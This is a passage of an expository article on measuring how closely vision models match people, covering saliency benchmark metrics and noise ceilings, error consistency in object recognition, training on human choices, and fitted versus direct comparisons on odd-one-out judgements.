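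On the raw maps, the metrics disagreed strongly. AUC ranked the models almost exactly as information gain did, but a variant of KL had no relation to information gain. This variant compares the saliency values at fixated pixels with the values elsewhere, and it gives a map and its photographic negative the same score. After the conversion, every metric correlated highly with information gain, though the ranking still changed slightly for four of them.

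The conversion also made the distances between models meaningful. A centre map gained 0.89 bits per fixation over a uniform map, and a prediction from the other observers gained 2.1. The best model, an early neural network called eDN, gained 1.29, which is 34% of the way from the centre map to the prediction from the other observers. Measured by AUC, it would have been about 40% of the way.

Some disagreement remained because each model still had to use one map for most of the metrics. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2018) repeated the procedure with newer models. DeepGaze II came first and SalGAN second on AUC, shuffled AUC and information gain, but the order reversed on NSS, CC and KL. The procedure was also laborious because anyone comparing models needed access to all of them and had to adjust each one.

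DeepGaze II comes from a family of models that Kümmerer's group has developed since 2014. For each model, the group trains only a small network, which takes as input the internal activity of a network that has already learned another vision task. In the 2025 version, the small network has 26,460 trained parameters. The model blurs this network's output, adds a centre bias and rescales the result into probabilities that sum to 1.

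### A model, a metric and a map

The 2018 argument comes from Bayesian decision theory, which separates what someone believes from what they should do about it. Suppose you are unsure what a house will sell for and have to name one figure. You should name the mean of the possible prices, weighted by their probabilities, if the penalty is the squared error, and the median if it is the absolute error. The two figures can be far apart even though your beliefs are the same.

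Kümmerer and colleagues apply this to saliency with three definitions. A model is a probability density p over fixation locations in a given image. A metric M is a utility function, which gives a score to a map s once the fixations D are known. A map is the answer that the model should give to a particular metric:

s_M = the s that maximises E[M(s; D)], with the fixations D drawn from p

The map for each metric is the one that would score best on average if people's fixations followed the model's density. Calculating it requires no human data or retraining. One model therefore produces several maps, which can look very different.

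### The best map for each metric

In what follows, pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to pixel i and qᵢ is the value of the submitted map there.

AUC measures how often a map picks out the fixated pixel from a pair, a and b. Suppose the fixated pixel comes from the density p and the other from a distribution n. The likelihood of the pair is then p(a)n(b) if a was fixated and p(b)n(a) if b was. The best guess is a whenever p(a)/n(a) is larger than p(b)/n(b), so the best map is p/n. For ordinary AUC, n is uniform, so the best map is p itself.

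For shuffled AUC, n is the distribution of fixations on other photographs, so the best map is the density divided by the centre bias. In the invented picture with five strips, 40% of fixations fall on the first strip and 15% on each of the others. If fixations on other photographs follow the blob (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), division gives (4, 0.75, 0.375, 0.75, 1.5). The last strip's value is now four times the middle one's, although people look at both equally often. Shuffled AUC rises from 0.65 for the density to 0.72 for the divided map. Learning the centre bias therefore does not lower a model's score on this metric, provided that the model divides out the bias before scoring.

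NSS standardises the map so that its mean is zero and its length as a vector is fixed. The expected score is then proportional to Σ pᵢqᵢ, where p is the fixation density and q is the standardised map. Under these constraints, the sum is largest when q is p with its mean subtracted and its scale changed. Neither change affects the NSS score, so the density is again the best map.

The expected information gain is Σ pᵢ log qᵢ minus a baseline term that doesn't depend on q. Replacing q with p raises it by

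Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is never negative and is zero only if q = p. The best map is the density, this time with its exact values, because information gain is not invariant to scale or contrast.

KL scores the map against the blurred fixation map Q, which varies with the fixations people happen to make. The expected KL is a constant minus Σ E[Qᵢ] log qᵢ, so the previous argument applies with the average blurred fixation map, E[Q], in place of p. Blurring fixations and then averaging gives the same map as blurring the density, so the best map is the density blurred with the benchmark's kernel.

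The best map for CC is nearly the same. CC standardises each fixation map before comparing it, so the best map is the average of the standardised fixation maps. The blurred density only approximates this average, because the standard deviation differs a little from one set of fixations to the next. Kümmerer and colleagues tested this approximation on 100,000 simulated sets each of 1, 10 and 100 fixations and found almost no loss.

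SIM has no such formula. The overlap between two maps equals 1 − ½ Σ |Qᵢ − qᵢ|, so it falls as the total absolute error rises. If the map did not have to sum to 1, the best value for each pixel would therefore be its median across samples. When there are few fixations, most pixels are empty in most samples, so their medians are about zero. The researchers therefore start from the blurred density, simulate sets of fixations, and adjust the map step by step to raise its average score.

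The best SIM map also depends on the number of fixations per image in the dataset. With one fixation per image, a sparse map optimised for that case scores 0.094 and the blurred density 0.078. With 1,000 fixations, the same sparse map scores 0.576 and the blurred density 0.922. Recruiting more observers therefore changes which map scores best, even if the model's predictions about where people look stay the same, which seems a poor property for a measure of resemblance to people.

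### Testing the derived maps

The researchers invented a fixation density for the first experiment, so they knew the true distribution. They derived five maps from it, drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations, and scored every map on seven metrics. No map scored best on every metric. The map for AUC, which they had stretched so that all brightness levels were equally common, scored 0.897 on AUC but only 0.541 on SIM, where the best map reached 0.828. Its KL was 0.645, against 0.137 for the blurred density. All five maps came from the same true density, so these gaps are entirely due to the choice of map.

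The second experiment used six real models and all of MIT1003, with 15 observers. Five produced only maps, so Kümmerer and colleagues converted them into probability models as before, but without the blur. DeepGaze II was already a probability model. The table gives each model's score on each metric, using the map derived for that metric.

| Metric | AIM | BMS | eDN | OpenSALICON | SalGAN | DeepGaze II |
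|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC ↑ | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Shuffled AUC ↑ | 0.656 | 0.681 | 0.687 | 0.742 | 0.756 | 0.778 |
| NSS ↑ | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 2.14 | 2.22 | 2.49 |
| Information gain ↑ | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| CC ↑ | 0.606 | 0.624 | 0.625 | 0.738 | 0.765 | 0.807 |
| KL ↓ | 0.696 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.493 | 0.463 | 0.386 |
| SIM ↑ | 0.558 | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.636 | 0.655 | 0.685 |

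With the right map for each metric, DeepGaze II scores highest on every metric, and the other models keep the same order except on SIM, where BMS and eDN swap places by a margin of 0.0004. Unsuitable maps change the order. If every model is scored on its plain density, SalGAN beats DeepGaze II on CC by 0.749 to 0.733. Blurring adds 0.074 to DeepGaze II's score but only 0.016 to SalGAN's, presumably because SalGAN's density was already smooth. On NSS, DeepGaze II scores 1.33 with the map meant for AUC, which is lower than the weakest model in the table scores with the right map.

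Rounding in image files also lowers AUC slightly. Storing DeepGaze II's density with 256 brightness levels lowers its AUC by 0.004, about fifteen times the drop for AIM, because better models assign tiny but different probabilities to large parts of the image. Spreading the values evenly over the levels before saving nearly removes the loss.

### When the density is wrong

A derived map is the best one only if fixations follow the model's density. In the MIT1003 experiment, AIM's density was too sharp, so its NSS was slightly higher with the blurred map meant for CC (1.52) than with the density itself (1.50). A separate map trained directly on each metric could in principle beat the derived one. Kümmerer and colleagues saw no sign of this in the original maps of the four trained models, and suspect that any gain would be small.

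The scores on CAT2000, another of the benchmark's datasets, show larger failures. CAT2000 has 20 categories of image, including cartoons and fractals. In the results Kümmerer and colleagues published in 2025, the model UNISAL beats another model, ICF, on information gain, AUC and shuffled AUC, but trails it on NSS, CC, KL and SIM. Both have information gain scores, so the benchmark had a density for each. DeepGaze II beats CAT2000's centre map on information gain and AUC, but its NSS is 1.96, lower than the 2.09 that the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *results CAT2000* give the centre map.

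A likely reason is that these models' densities fit CAT2000 badly. Their information gains there range from −0.02 to 0.08 bits, so they predict fixations hardly any better than a map that ignores the image. When several densities are wrong in different ways, the metrics penalize those errors differently, and deriving the right map for each metric can't produce the same ranking across metrics. The rankings on MIT1003 are therefore consistent partly because the conversion had fitted five of the six models' densities to that dataset.

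### Agreement on one dataset

The seven metrics are all computed from one group of observers' fixations on one collection of photographs. They can therefore all produce the same ranking even if it wouldn't hold for other photographs or observers.

In their 2025 study, Kümmerer and colleagues tested how well results carry over between five datasets. A model trained on one dataset and tested on another had about 40% less information gain than a model trained on all five. Even after training on the four other datasets, 58% of that gap remained.

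Much of the remaining gap came from differences between the datasets in a few general settings. The new model has fewer than 20 parameters for these, covering the size of the objects that attract attention, how strongly different objects attract it (a face more than a house, for example), how widely fixations scatter around an object, and the shape and strength of the centre bias. Adjusting only these parameters to the new dataset closed 76% of the remaining gap, and 50 images were nearly enough to do it.

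Some of the settings depend more on the experiment than on human vision in general. For example, the strength of the preference for salient objects varied with how long each image stayed on the screen. A high score on one benchmark therefore partly reflects how well the model's settings match that laboratory's procedure.

Which model looks better can also depend on the dataset. With its settings averaged over the training datasets, the new model has a higher information gain than its predecessor, DeepGaze IIE, on MIT1003 (1.17 bits versus 1.11), but a lower one on DAEMONS (0.54 versus 1.01), a dataset with very different settings. AUC ranks the two models in the same order as information gain on both datasets, so comparing metrics on either dataset alone would not have revealed the problem. After the researchers adjusted the settings to DAEMONS, the new model scored 1.15 bits there.

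### A ceiling that was too low

The 2025 model also scored above the noise ceiling on several datasets, so the estimate of the ceiling must have been too low.

Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, trace the problem to the way researchers turn a few dozen fixations into a density. The usual method puts a blob of the same width on every fixation. This blurs real detail where fixations crowd together on a face, and where they are sparse it treats single glances as if they were a pattern. Their method first makes a rough density p̃ and then gives each fixation j its own width:

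hⱼ = α / √p̃(xⱼ)

so that blobs shrink in crowded regions and grow in empty ones. It then mixes the result with a centre map, a uniform map and the prediction of the 2025 model, now called DeepGaze MSDB. For every image, it chooses the mixing weights and widths that best predict each observer from the rest. The ceilings rose on all three of the benchmark's test sets, shown here in bits per fixation over the centre map.

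| Test set | DeepGaze MSDB | Old ceiling | New ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT300 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| CAT2000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| COCO-Freeview | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

On COCO-Freeview, which has only 10 observers per image, the model drops from 123% of the ceiling to 94%. The change is larger in video, where one of the best models had scored 1.91 bits against a ceiling of 2.00, and the new ceiling is 3.05.

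An obvious objection is that the ceiling now includes the model being evaluated against it. Agrawal and colleagues reply that the model adds knowledge from other images and never saw the image in question during training. They also obtained substantial gains without the model. This answers the worry about leaked data, but the evaluation is still circular. The method can give the model all the weight whenever that predicts best, so DeepGaze MSDB could hardly have scored above the new ceiling. The method also tunes five parameters per image on the same score that it reports, which probably raises the ceiling slightly. The new figures are better estimates of how predictable people are, and they will change again when someone builds a better model.

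The benchmark's "upper gold standard" errs in the opposite direction. It pools all observers' fixations and scores the pooled density on those same fixations, so each fixation helps to predict itself. On MIT1003, this inflates the estimate by 0.30 to 0.35 bits, about as much as the whole improvement from the new method.

For AUC, NSS and information gain, revising the density changes only the ceiling. CC, KL and SIM use the density as the target, so revising it changes every model's score and can change the ranking. A blur width that varies between fixations would also complicate the 2018 repair, because the formula for the best CC and KL map assumes one fixed blur. Researchers would have to find that map by simulation, as they already do for SIM.

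### The benchmark now

Kümmerer and colleagues run the benchmark with three test sets, MIT300, CAT2000 and COCO-Freeview. A team can submit either a probability model or a plain map. The benchmark derives the best map for each metric from a probability model, and scores a plain map as it is. DeepGaze MSDB leads on all three sets, and on MIT300 it leads on all seven metrics.

The leaderboard mixes both types of entry, so the metrics still disagree about the plain maps. On MIT300, EML-NET scores slightly better than SalFBNet on NSS (2.49 to 2.47), but its KL is twice as bad (0.84 to 0.42). We can't tell from these numbers whether EML-NET predicts where people look less accurately or its submitted map just doesn't suit KL.

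The repair does not yet cover earth mover's distance, because the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark has no formula for the map that scores best on that metric. The new scoring code also differs from the original in several details. For example, it counts repeated fixations on the same pixel separately, and it no longer forces at least one pixel to have zero probability under SIM. In July 2023, the organisers found that they had blurred the CAT2000 fixations with the wrong width and had subtracted the wrong baseline from information gain. They corrected both errors and rescored every model, which changed the results slightly on four of the seven metrics.

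## Object recognition: equal accuracy, different mistakes

Saliency models can be judged only against where people looked, but in object recognition every photograph has a correct label, so researchers can score both people and networks on accuracy. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two observers recognize objects in similar ways, because it doesn't show which images each got wrong. Both could name 90% of the images correctly while one fails on blurred animals and the other on vehicles seen from behind.

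Error consistency measures how far two observers get the same images right and the same images wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare networks with people. The formula is Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists and medical researchers already used to measure agreement between raters.

### Agreement beyond chance

Mark every response as right or wrong. Let p_A and p_B be the two observers' accuracies, and p_obs the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. On its own, p_obs is misleading, because two accurate observers agree on most images wherever their errors fall. If their errors were independent, both would be right with probability p_A p_B and both wrong with probability (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), so chance alone gives an agreement of

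p_exp = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

Kappa is the distance from chance to the observed agreement, as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

It is 0 when the errors are independent, 1 when they coincide exactly, and negative when the observers share fewer errors than expected by chance. In the invented example below, two pairs of observers each see 200 images.

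| | Both 90% accurate | Both 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per observer | 20 | 80 |
| Shared errors expected by chance | 2 | 32 |
| Shared errors observed | 5 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 60% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 52% |
| κ | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The accurate pair agrees on far more images, but κ is one sixth for both pairs (0.03/0.18 for the accurate pair and 0.08/0.48 for the other). Counting shared errors also gives one sixth. The accurate pair shares 3 more errors than expected by chance, out of a maximum of 18 more, and the other pair shares 8 more, out of a maximum of 48 more.

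Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ more concretely in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If B copies A's result on a share c of the images and otherwise responds independently, with the same accuracy as A, they agree on c + (1 − c)p_exp of the images. Putting this into the formula gives κ = c. We would therefore see a κ of 0.17 if B copied A on about one image in six.

### People and networks in 2020

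Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen standard convolutional networks, which build up their analysis of an image from small local filters. The networks dated from 2012 onwards and had all learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. One experiment used 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the researchers counted the shape as the correct answer. Two others used 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. For ordinary photographs, the researchers had data from only two people.

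On the cue conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Networks agreed with one another much more than people did, even when the networks had different designs. The highest κ in the study, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from another family.

Geirhos and colleagues found no relation between ImageNet accuracy and κ on cue conflict images or line drawings, a positive one on silhouettes, and a negative one on ordinary photographs. These results went against the common expectation that progress on ImageNet was also progress towards human-like vision. That expectation was supported by evidence that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting the firing of neurons in visual cortex.

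CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network as they do in the brain, and its designers had called it the best current model of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. But its κ with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's and slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Its κ with ResNet-50 was much higher, at 0.711.

The networks may have agreed so closely because they had learned the same shortcuts from the same photographs. In support of this, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reports that two copies of one network trained on different datasets agreed less than two very different networks trained on the same dataset.

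### A limit set by accuracy

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still depends on accuracy. If one observer is right on 78% of the images and the other on 18%, they must disagree on at least 60% of them. The highest possible κ is therefore

κ_max = (1 − |p_A − p_B| − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

These accuracies, from people and ResNet-50 on the cue conflict images, give a maximum κ of about 0.12. ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half of that. On line drawings, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 14%, which gives a maximum of about 0.05, so κ could not have been far above zero. On silhouettes, the accuracies were 75% and 54%, which allows a κ of up to 0.55, and networks came closer to people in this experiment.

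So the gap between 0.331 and 0.068 cannot be taken at face value, since the limit was much higher for pairs of people, who had similar accuracies. The networks recognised objects differently from people because they mostly ignored shape, but that was already clear from their accuracy. The comparison among the networks is more reliable, because CORnet-S, ResNet-50 and AlexNet were all right on 18% or 19% of the cue conflict images and so had nearly the same limit.

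The same limit probably helps to explain a puzzling result from a larger, later dataset called model-vs-human, which contains 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. A patterned mask followed each image to cut short any further processing. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* tested 52 models on the dataset. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, though people still agreed with one another more than with any model. On five sets, people were generally more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, the models were generally more accurate than people, but the most accurate models were no more consistent with people than the rest. Improving a model's accuracy brings it closer to human accuracy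 on the five sets, which raises the maximum κ, but moves it further away on the other twelve, which lowers the maximum.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time. Kappa then equals the share of responses the model copies from people, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes scores easier to interpret, but accuracy still limits how high kappa can be. A model that is right on 90% of such images can't copy more than a fifth of its responses from people, because half of the copied responses would be wrong. Its kappa therefore can't exceed 0.2.

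Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, try to avoid the problem by measuring how strongly each system favours one answer. For two categories, such as cars and planes, they find the direction in a system's internal activity that best separates them and record how far along it each image falls. They then correlate these positions between systems. Two monkeys' visual areas correlated at 0.57 with each other, while 43 networks averaged 0.29 with the monkeys. The networks therefore still differ from the monkeys on a measure much less tied to accuracy, although the evidence concerns monkeys' neurons, not people's choices. Unlike in the κ results, the networks were about as similar to one another as the monkeys were.

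### Blurring the images

For several years, the models with the highest κ on model-vs-human were very large and trained on huge datasets. Then researchers turned Imagen, an image generator, into a classifier. It reached 0.31, and they suggested that learning to generate images might have made its errors more human. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Shrinking images the same way for OpenCLIP, an ordinary classifier, raised its κ from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring them instead raised it to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people.

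The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average. The closer match in accuracy probably explains little of the gain, since the original averages already allowed a κ of up to 0.84. Those averages could, however, hide larger mismatches on particular distortions. Wolff and colleagues attribute the gain to the limits of the eye, because people who see an image for 200 milliseconds are mostly sensitive to coarse detail, and the best blur removes roughly what they would miss.

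If the human participants only glimpsed each image, the score measures a model's resemblance to people in that condition. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares models with people under several viewing conditions, including a brief glimpse and a search in which they know what to look for. It counts the images on which a model and the majority of people disagree, then divides by the number expected if the model's errors fell at random. The division is needed to correct for accuracy. If the errors of the model SigLIP fell at random, it would disagree with the glimpsing group on about 430 of 960 items and with the searching group on about 410, so raw counts would make it look closer to the searchers because of accuracy alone.

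Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest κ any set of responses could achieve on model-vs-human is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. This κ is well above the agreement between people, presumably because responses chosen to suit everyone can avoid mistakes particular to one person. As accuracy approaches 100%, the best possible κ falls to zero, so no model can maximize both accuracy and κ.

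### Which differences are larger than the noise

In the example with 200 images, the accurate pair's κ would drop from 0.17 to zero if the pair shared two errors instead of five. Many of the conditions in model-vs-human have only 160 images, and its published κ values don't include intervals for individual models.

Klein and colleagues computed intervals by bootstrapping. This method draws N images at random with replacement from the original N, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both observers' responses to each drawn image together and recalculates κ. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The benchmark averages κ over people, then over strengths of a distortion, then over distortions, so Klein and colleagues repeated the whole calculation, including the averaging, 10,000 times.

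The gap between people and models remained after resampling, but differences between models often did not hold up, since every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original order and the resampled ones was 0.88, which means about 94% of model pairs kept their order. The broad ranking is therefore fairly stable, but the exact positions are not. When Klein and colleagues estimated intervals for the κ scores on Brain-Score, a leaderboard for brain-like models, one model was clearly first, and any of the other nine in the top ten could have been second.

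However, checking whether two intervals overlap is a crude way to compare models. All the models were compared with the same people on the same images, so some of the sampling error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. An interval for the difference can exclude zero even if the two separate intervals overlap.

For new experiments, Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still 0.2 wide at 400 trials. Near-perfect accuracy is a further problem because any resample in which one observer makes no errors has a κ of zero. *LAION-C* reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models on newer distortions, but it has only one human response per image, so these values can't be compared with agreement between people.

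### Which wrong answer

Kappa treats all wrong answers alike. If one observer calls a bear a cat and another calls it a book, they count as agreeing, since both are wrong. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* to argue for comparing the wrong answers themselves.

The simplest measure is wrong-category agreement, the share of joint errors on which both observers choose the same wrong category. It doesn't correct for chance. If both observers answer "dog" in 60% of their joint errors and "cat" in the other 40%, they will choose the same animal 52% of the time even if their choices are unrelated. Xu and colleagues therefore apply Cohen's kappa again, this time to the categories chosen in joint errors, and call the result misclassification agreement. It needs plenty of joint errors, but the accurate pair in the example above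 has only five.

One kind of agreement can be high while the other is low. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the distortions in model-vs-human by how much they lowered people's accuracy and calculated both measures at each level. At very low contrast, people agreed strongly on which images were unrecognisable but seldom gave the same wrong answer. One type of mild warping produced the opposite pattern, with rather low error consistency but unusually high agreement on the wrong category.

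Difficulty also changed the ranking of models. On mild distortions, convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did, which process an image as a set of patches. On severe distortions the order reversed, as the convolutional networks' scores fell almost to zero. A single score pooled over all distortions would hide this reversal. Models trained on both images and text scored well at both levels, but none agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. The ranking is based on the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement, so a model can rank above another despite scoring lower on one of the two measures.

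### Training on people's choices

The natural way to make a model err like people is to train it on their answers. *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) tested this with two pairs of small models that take images and text. Each pair had a base model and a "decision" version that a developer had trained further to choose among fixed options. Before any training on human choices, the decision versions predicted people better than the base models did in all six comparisons on a separate dataset. After both models in a pair had learned from the same human choices, the decision version did better in six of 18 comparisons and worse in four, with eight unresolved.

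The main comparison was between two ways of training on the same model-vs-human images. One copy of each model learned the distribution of people's choices for each image, and another learned only the correct label. Hou held out blurred images, noisy images and sketches in turn and trained each combination three times, which gives 36 comparisons across the four models. Hou then tested the models on the held-out distortion and on ImageNet16H, an independent experiment with 4,800 noisy images and 28,997 responses from 145 people, after removing any photograph whose original was in the training or validation data.

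Hou scored the models on negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better. Each comparison has a bootstrapped interval for the difference, and "unresolved" means the interval includes zero.

| Test | Human choices better | Unresolved | Correct labels better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out distortion | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| ImageNet16H | 0 | 7 | 29 |

Training on human choices helped with a new distortion in the same experiment but mostly hurt in a different experiment. However, on ImageNet16H trials where the person was wrong, the models trained on human choices gave that person's exact wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often. The increase appeared for all three held-out distortions, and every interval was above zero.

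Both results are possible because NLL has two parts. For one image, let a be the share of people who chose the correct category and b the probability that the model gave it. Let h̃ and p̃ be the people's and the model's distributions over the wrong categories alone, each rescaled to sum to 1. The average NLL over the people who saw the image is then

NLL = [−a log b − (1 − a) log(1 − b)] + (1 − a) [−Σₖ h̃ₖ log p̃ₖ]

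The split follows from writing each wrong category's probability as (1 − b)p̃ₖ, the chance of an error times the chance of choosing category k given an error. The first bracket, the correctness term, measures how well the model predicts whether people will be right. The rest, the error-content term, measures how well the model predicts which wrong answers people give, weighted by how often they err.

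Suppose ten people see two pictures of bears. All ten recognise the first, but on the second, four say bear and six say dog. A model trained on human choices gives bear a probability of 0.60 on the first picture. On the second, it gives 0.35 to bear, 0.60 to dog and 0.05 to cat. A model trained on correct labels gives bear 0.90 on the first picture, and on the second it gives 0.50 to bear, 0.40 to dog and 0.10 to cat.

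| Average over both pictures | Trained on human choices | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness term | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Error-content term | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| NLL | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| People's errors matched by the model's top choice | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The model trained on human choices predicts every mistake but still has the worse NLL, because it assigned too low a probability to the correct label for a bear that everyone recognised.

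On ImageNet16H, training on correct labels did better on the correctness term in 32 of the 36 comparisons. Training on human choices did better on the error-content term in five, and the other 31 were unresolved. Much of the human-choice models' disadvantage on correctness came from easy images, as in the example. On images that every observer had classified correctly, correct-label training was better in 23 comparisons and worse in three.

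On ImageNet16H, the evidence that training on human choices taught the models which mistakes people make is therefore weaker than the matching result suggests. That result pools all four models and three training runs, so it can detect smaller effects than the 36 separate comparisons can. It also counts a match whenever the model's top choice is the person's wrong answer, so a model that errs more often on difficult images has more chances to match. Wrong-category agreement removes that advantage by considering only trials on which both the model and the person were wrong. On the held-out distortions, the error-content term favoured human choices in all 36 comparisons, but wrong-category agreement improved in about half of them and was unresolved in the rest.

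The models may have learned how often people err in one particular experiment. People were right on 63% to 65% of the training images but on 78% of ImageNet16H. General overcaution can't be the whole explanation, because correct-label training still did better in 35 of 36 comparisons after Hou used a fifth of the ImageNet16H photographs to adjust the models' confidence and their preference for each category, then tested them on the rest. When Hou trained and tested the models within ImageNet16H, training on human choices gave the better NLL in 10 of 12 comparisons, with the other two unresolved. Human choices are therefore useful training data for predicting people in the same experiment, but the images, observers and procedure all changed between the two datasets, and Hou's design can't separate their effects.

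Blurring had made OpenCLIP's errors more humanlike on model-vs-human, but that improvement also did not carry over to ImageNet16H. There, unblurred OpenCLIP had a better NLL than the models trained on human choices in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were unresolved. With the blur, it had a worse NLL in all 36.

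## Odd-one-out judgements: when a fitted comparison picks the wrong model

Hou's training changed the networks, but researchers more often leave a network unchanged and fit a mapping on top of it so that its activity predicts people's answers as well as possible. They then take a high fitted score as a sign that the network represents objects much as people do. Odd-one-out judgements are useful for checking this inference because the data are simple enough that researchers can simulate whole experiments in which they know the right answer.

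### From similarities to choices

The judgements come from the THINGS collection, in which people pick the odd one out of three photographs. Nobody gives a rating, so differences in how people use rating scales don't matter. Some triplets have an obvious answer (cat, dog, candelabra) and others don't (knife, table, candelabra). Hebart and colleagues count 1.06 billion possible triplets of the 1,854 objects, so the 4.70 million choices cover less than half a percent of them.

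To get a choice from a network, researchers compute the similarity S between each pair of images from the activity in one layer. The most similar pair stays together, and the remaining image is the odd one out. A softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities:

p(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

The temperature T controls how consistent the choices are. Suppose the similarity is 2 for cat and dog, 0.5 for dog and candelabra, and 0 for cat and candelabra. The candelabra is then the odd one out with probability 0.74 at T = 1 and 0.54 at T = 2. The candelabra is the most likely answer at any temperature, so T doesn't affect accuracy, the share of triplets where the network's most likely answer matches the person's.

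A direct comparison uses the network's similarities as they are. A fitted comparison first multiplies the activity xᵢ for each image by a matrix W:

S_ij = (W xᵢ) · (W xⱼ)

Researchers choose the matrix W that minimizes the sum of the negative log-likelihood of the human choices and a regularization penalty on W. The matrix can strengthen some units, weaken others and mix them. For a layer with 1,024 units, it has about a million entries. To check for overfitting, researchers test W only on triplets made up of objects that did not appear in the training triplets.

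Suppose a network has two units, one for animals and one for green things. Its activity is (1, 3) for a lizard, (0, 3) for a leaf and (1, 0) for a dog. Measured by dot product, the similarity is 9 for lizard and leaf, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for leaf and dog, so the network's odd one out is the dog, whereas most people would presumably pick the leaf. If fitting multiplies the animal unit by 4, the similarity of lizard and dog rises to 16, and the leaf becomes the odd one out. A second network, whose animal unit was four times as strong from the start, has these same similarities without any fitting. A fitted comparison scores the two networks the same, although only the second grouped the lizard with the dog before it was fitted to human data.

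### What fitting does to the ranking

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) made both comparisons for a large set of vision networks in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, using an earlier release of 1.46 million choices. In the direct comparison, a network's odd-one-out accuracy was almost unrelated to its ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.10) and unrelated to its size. Networks with the same training objective scored about the same even when their architectures differed, but changing the objective while keeping the architecture changed the score substantially.

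Most of these findings held after fitting. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was still weak (0.22), and direct and fitted scores correlated at 0.77 for the layer researchers usually compare. But fitting narrowed the differences between training objectives and made the effect of training data clearer. In the direct comparison, networks trained on images with captions were among the worst on triplets where the choice depended on vehicles. After fitting, they and a network trained on a very large labelled collection were the best on almost every concept. The best networks reached 60% to 61.5%, against a noise ceiling of 67.2%.

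Individual networks can still shift a lot between the two scores when the correlation is 0.77. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) reports both scores for 20 networks on the larger dataset, and six of those networks are shown below.

| Network | Direct | Fitted | Direct rank | Fitted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 59.3% | 1 | 2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 59.6% | 2 | 1 |
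| VGG19 | 46.8% | 55.7% | 3 | 11 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 44.9% | 53.5% | 6 | 16 |
| SimCLR | 38.8% | 56.9% | 17 | 5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 50.7% | 20 | 20 |

Across all 20 networks, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.59. Fitting also reduces the gap between the best and worst networks from 16.8 to 8.9 percentage points.

Direct scores have a weakness too, because they depend on how the researcher defines similarity. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) report 52.8% for CLIP ResNet-50 without fitting, five points above the figure in the table. The main reason for the gap is probably that they used cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of the activity, while Avitan and Golan used the inner product, which doesn't. After fitting, the two studies' results agree to within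 half a point.

The 2023 study also shows that a fitted score can reveal little about a network's finer structure. An unrestricted W moved images around so much that only 12.2% kept their nearest neighbour. When one CLIP network had to learn new categories from five examples each, this W cut its accuracy from 67.7% to 47.6%. After Muttenthaler and colleagues added a penalty for disturbing local similarities, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour and the five-example accuracy rose to 69.9%. Yet both versions matched 60.1% of the human choices. Random triplets seldom contain two breeds of dog, so the human data mostly test broad categories and not how images are arranged within them.

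### Training networks towards human judgements

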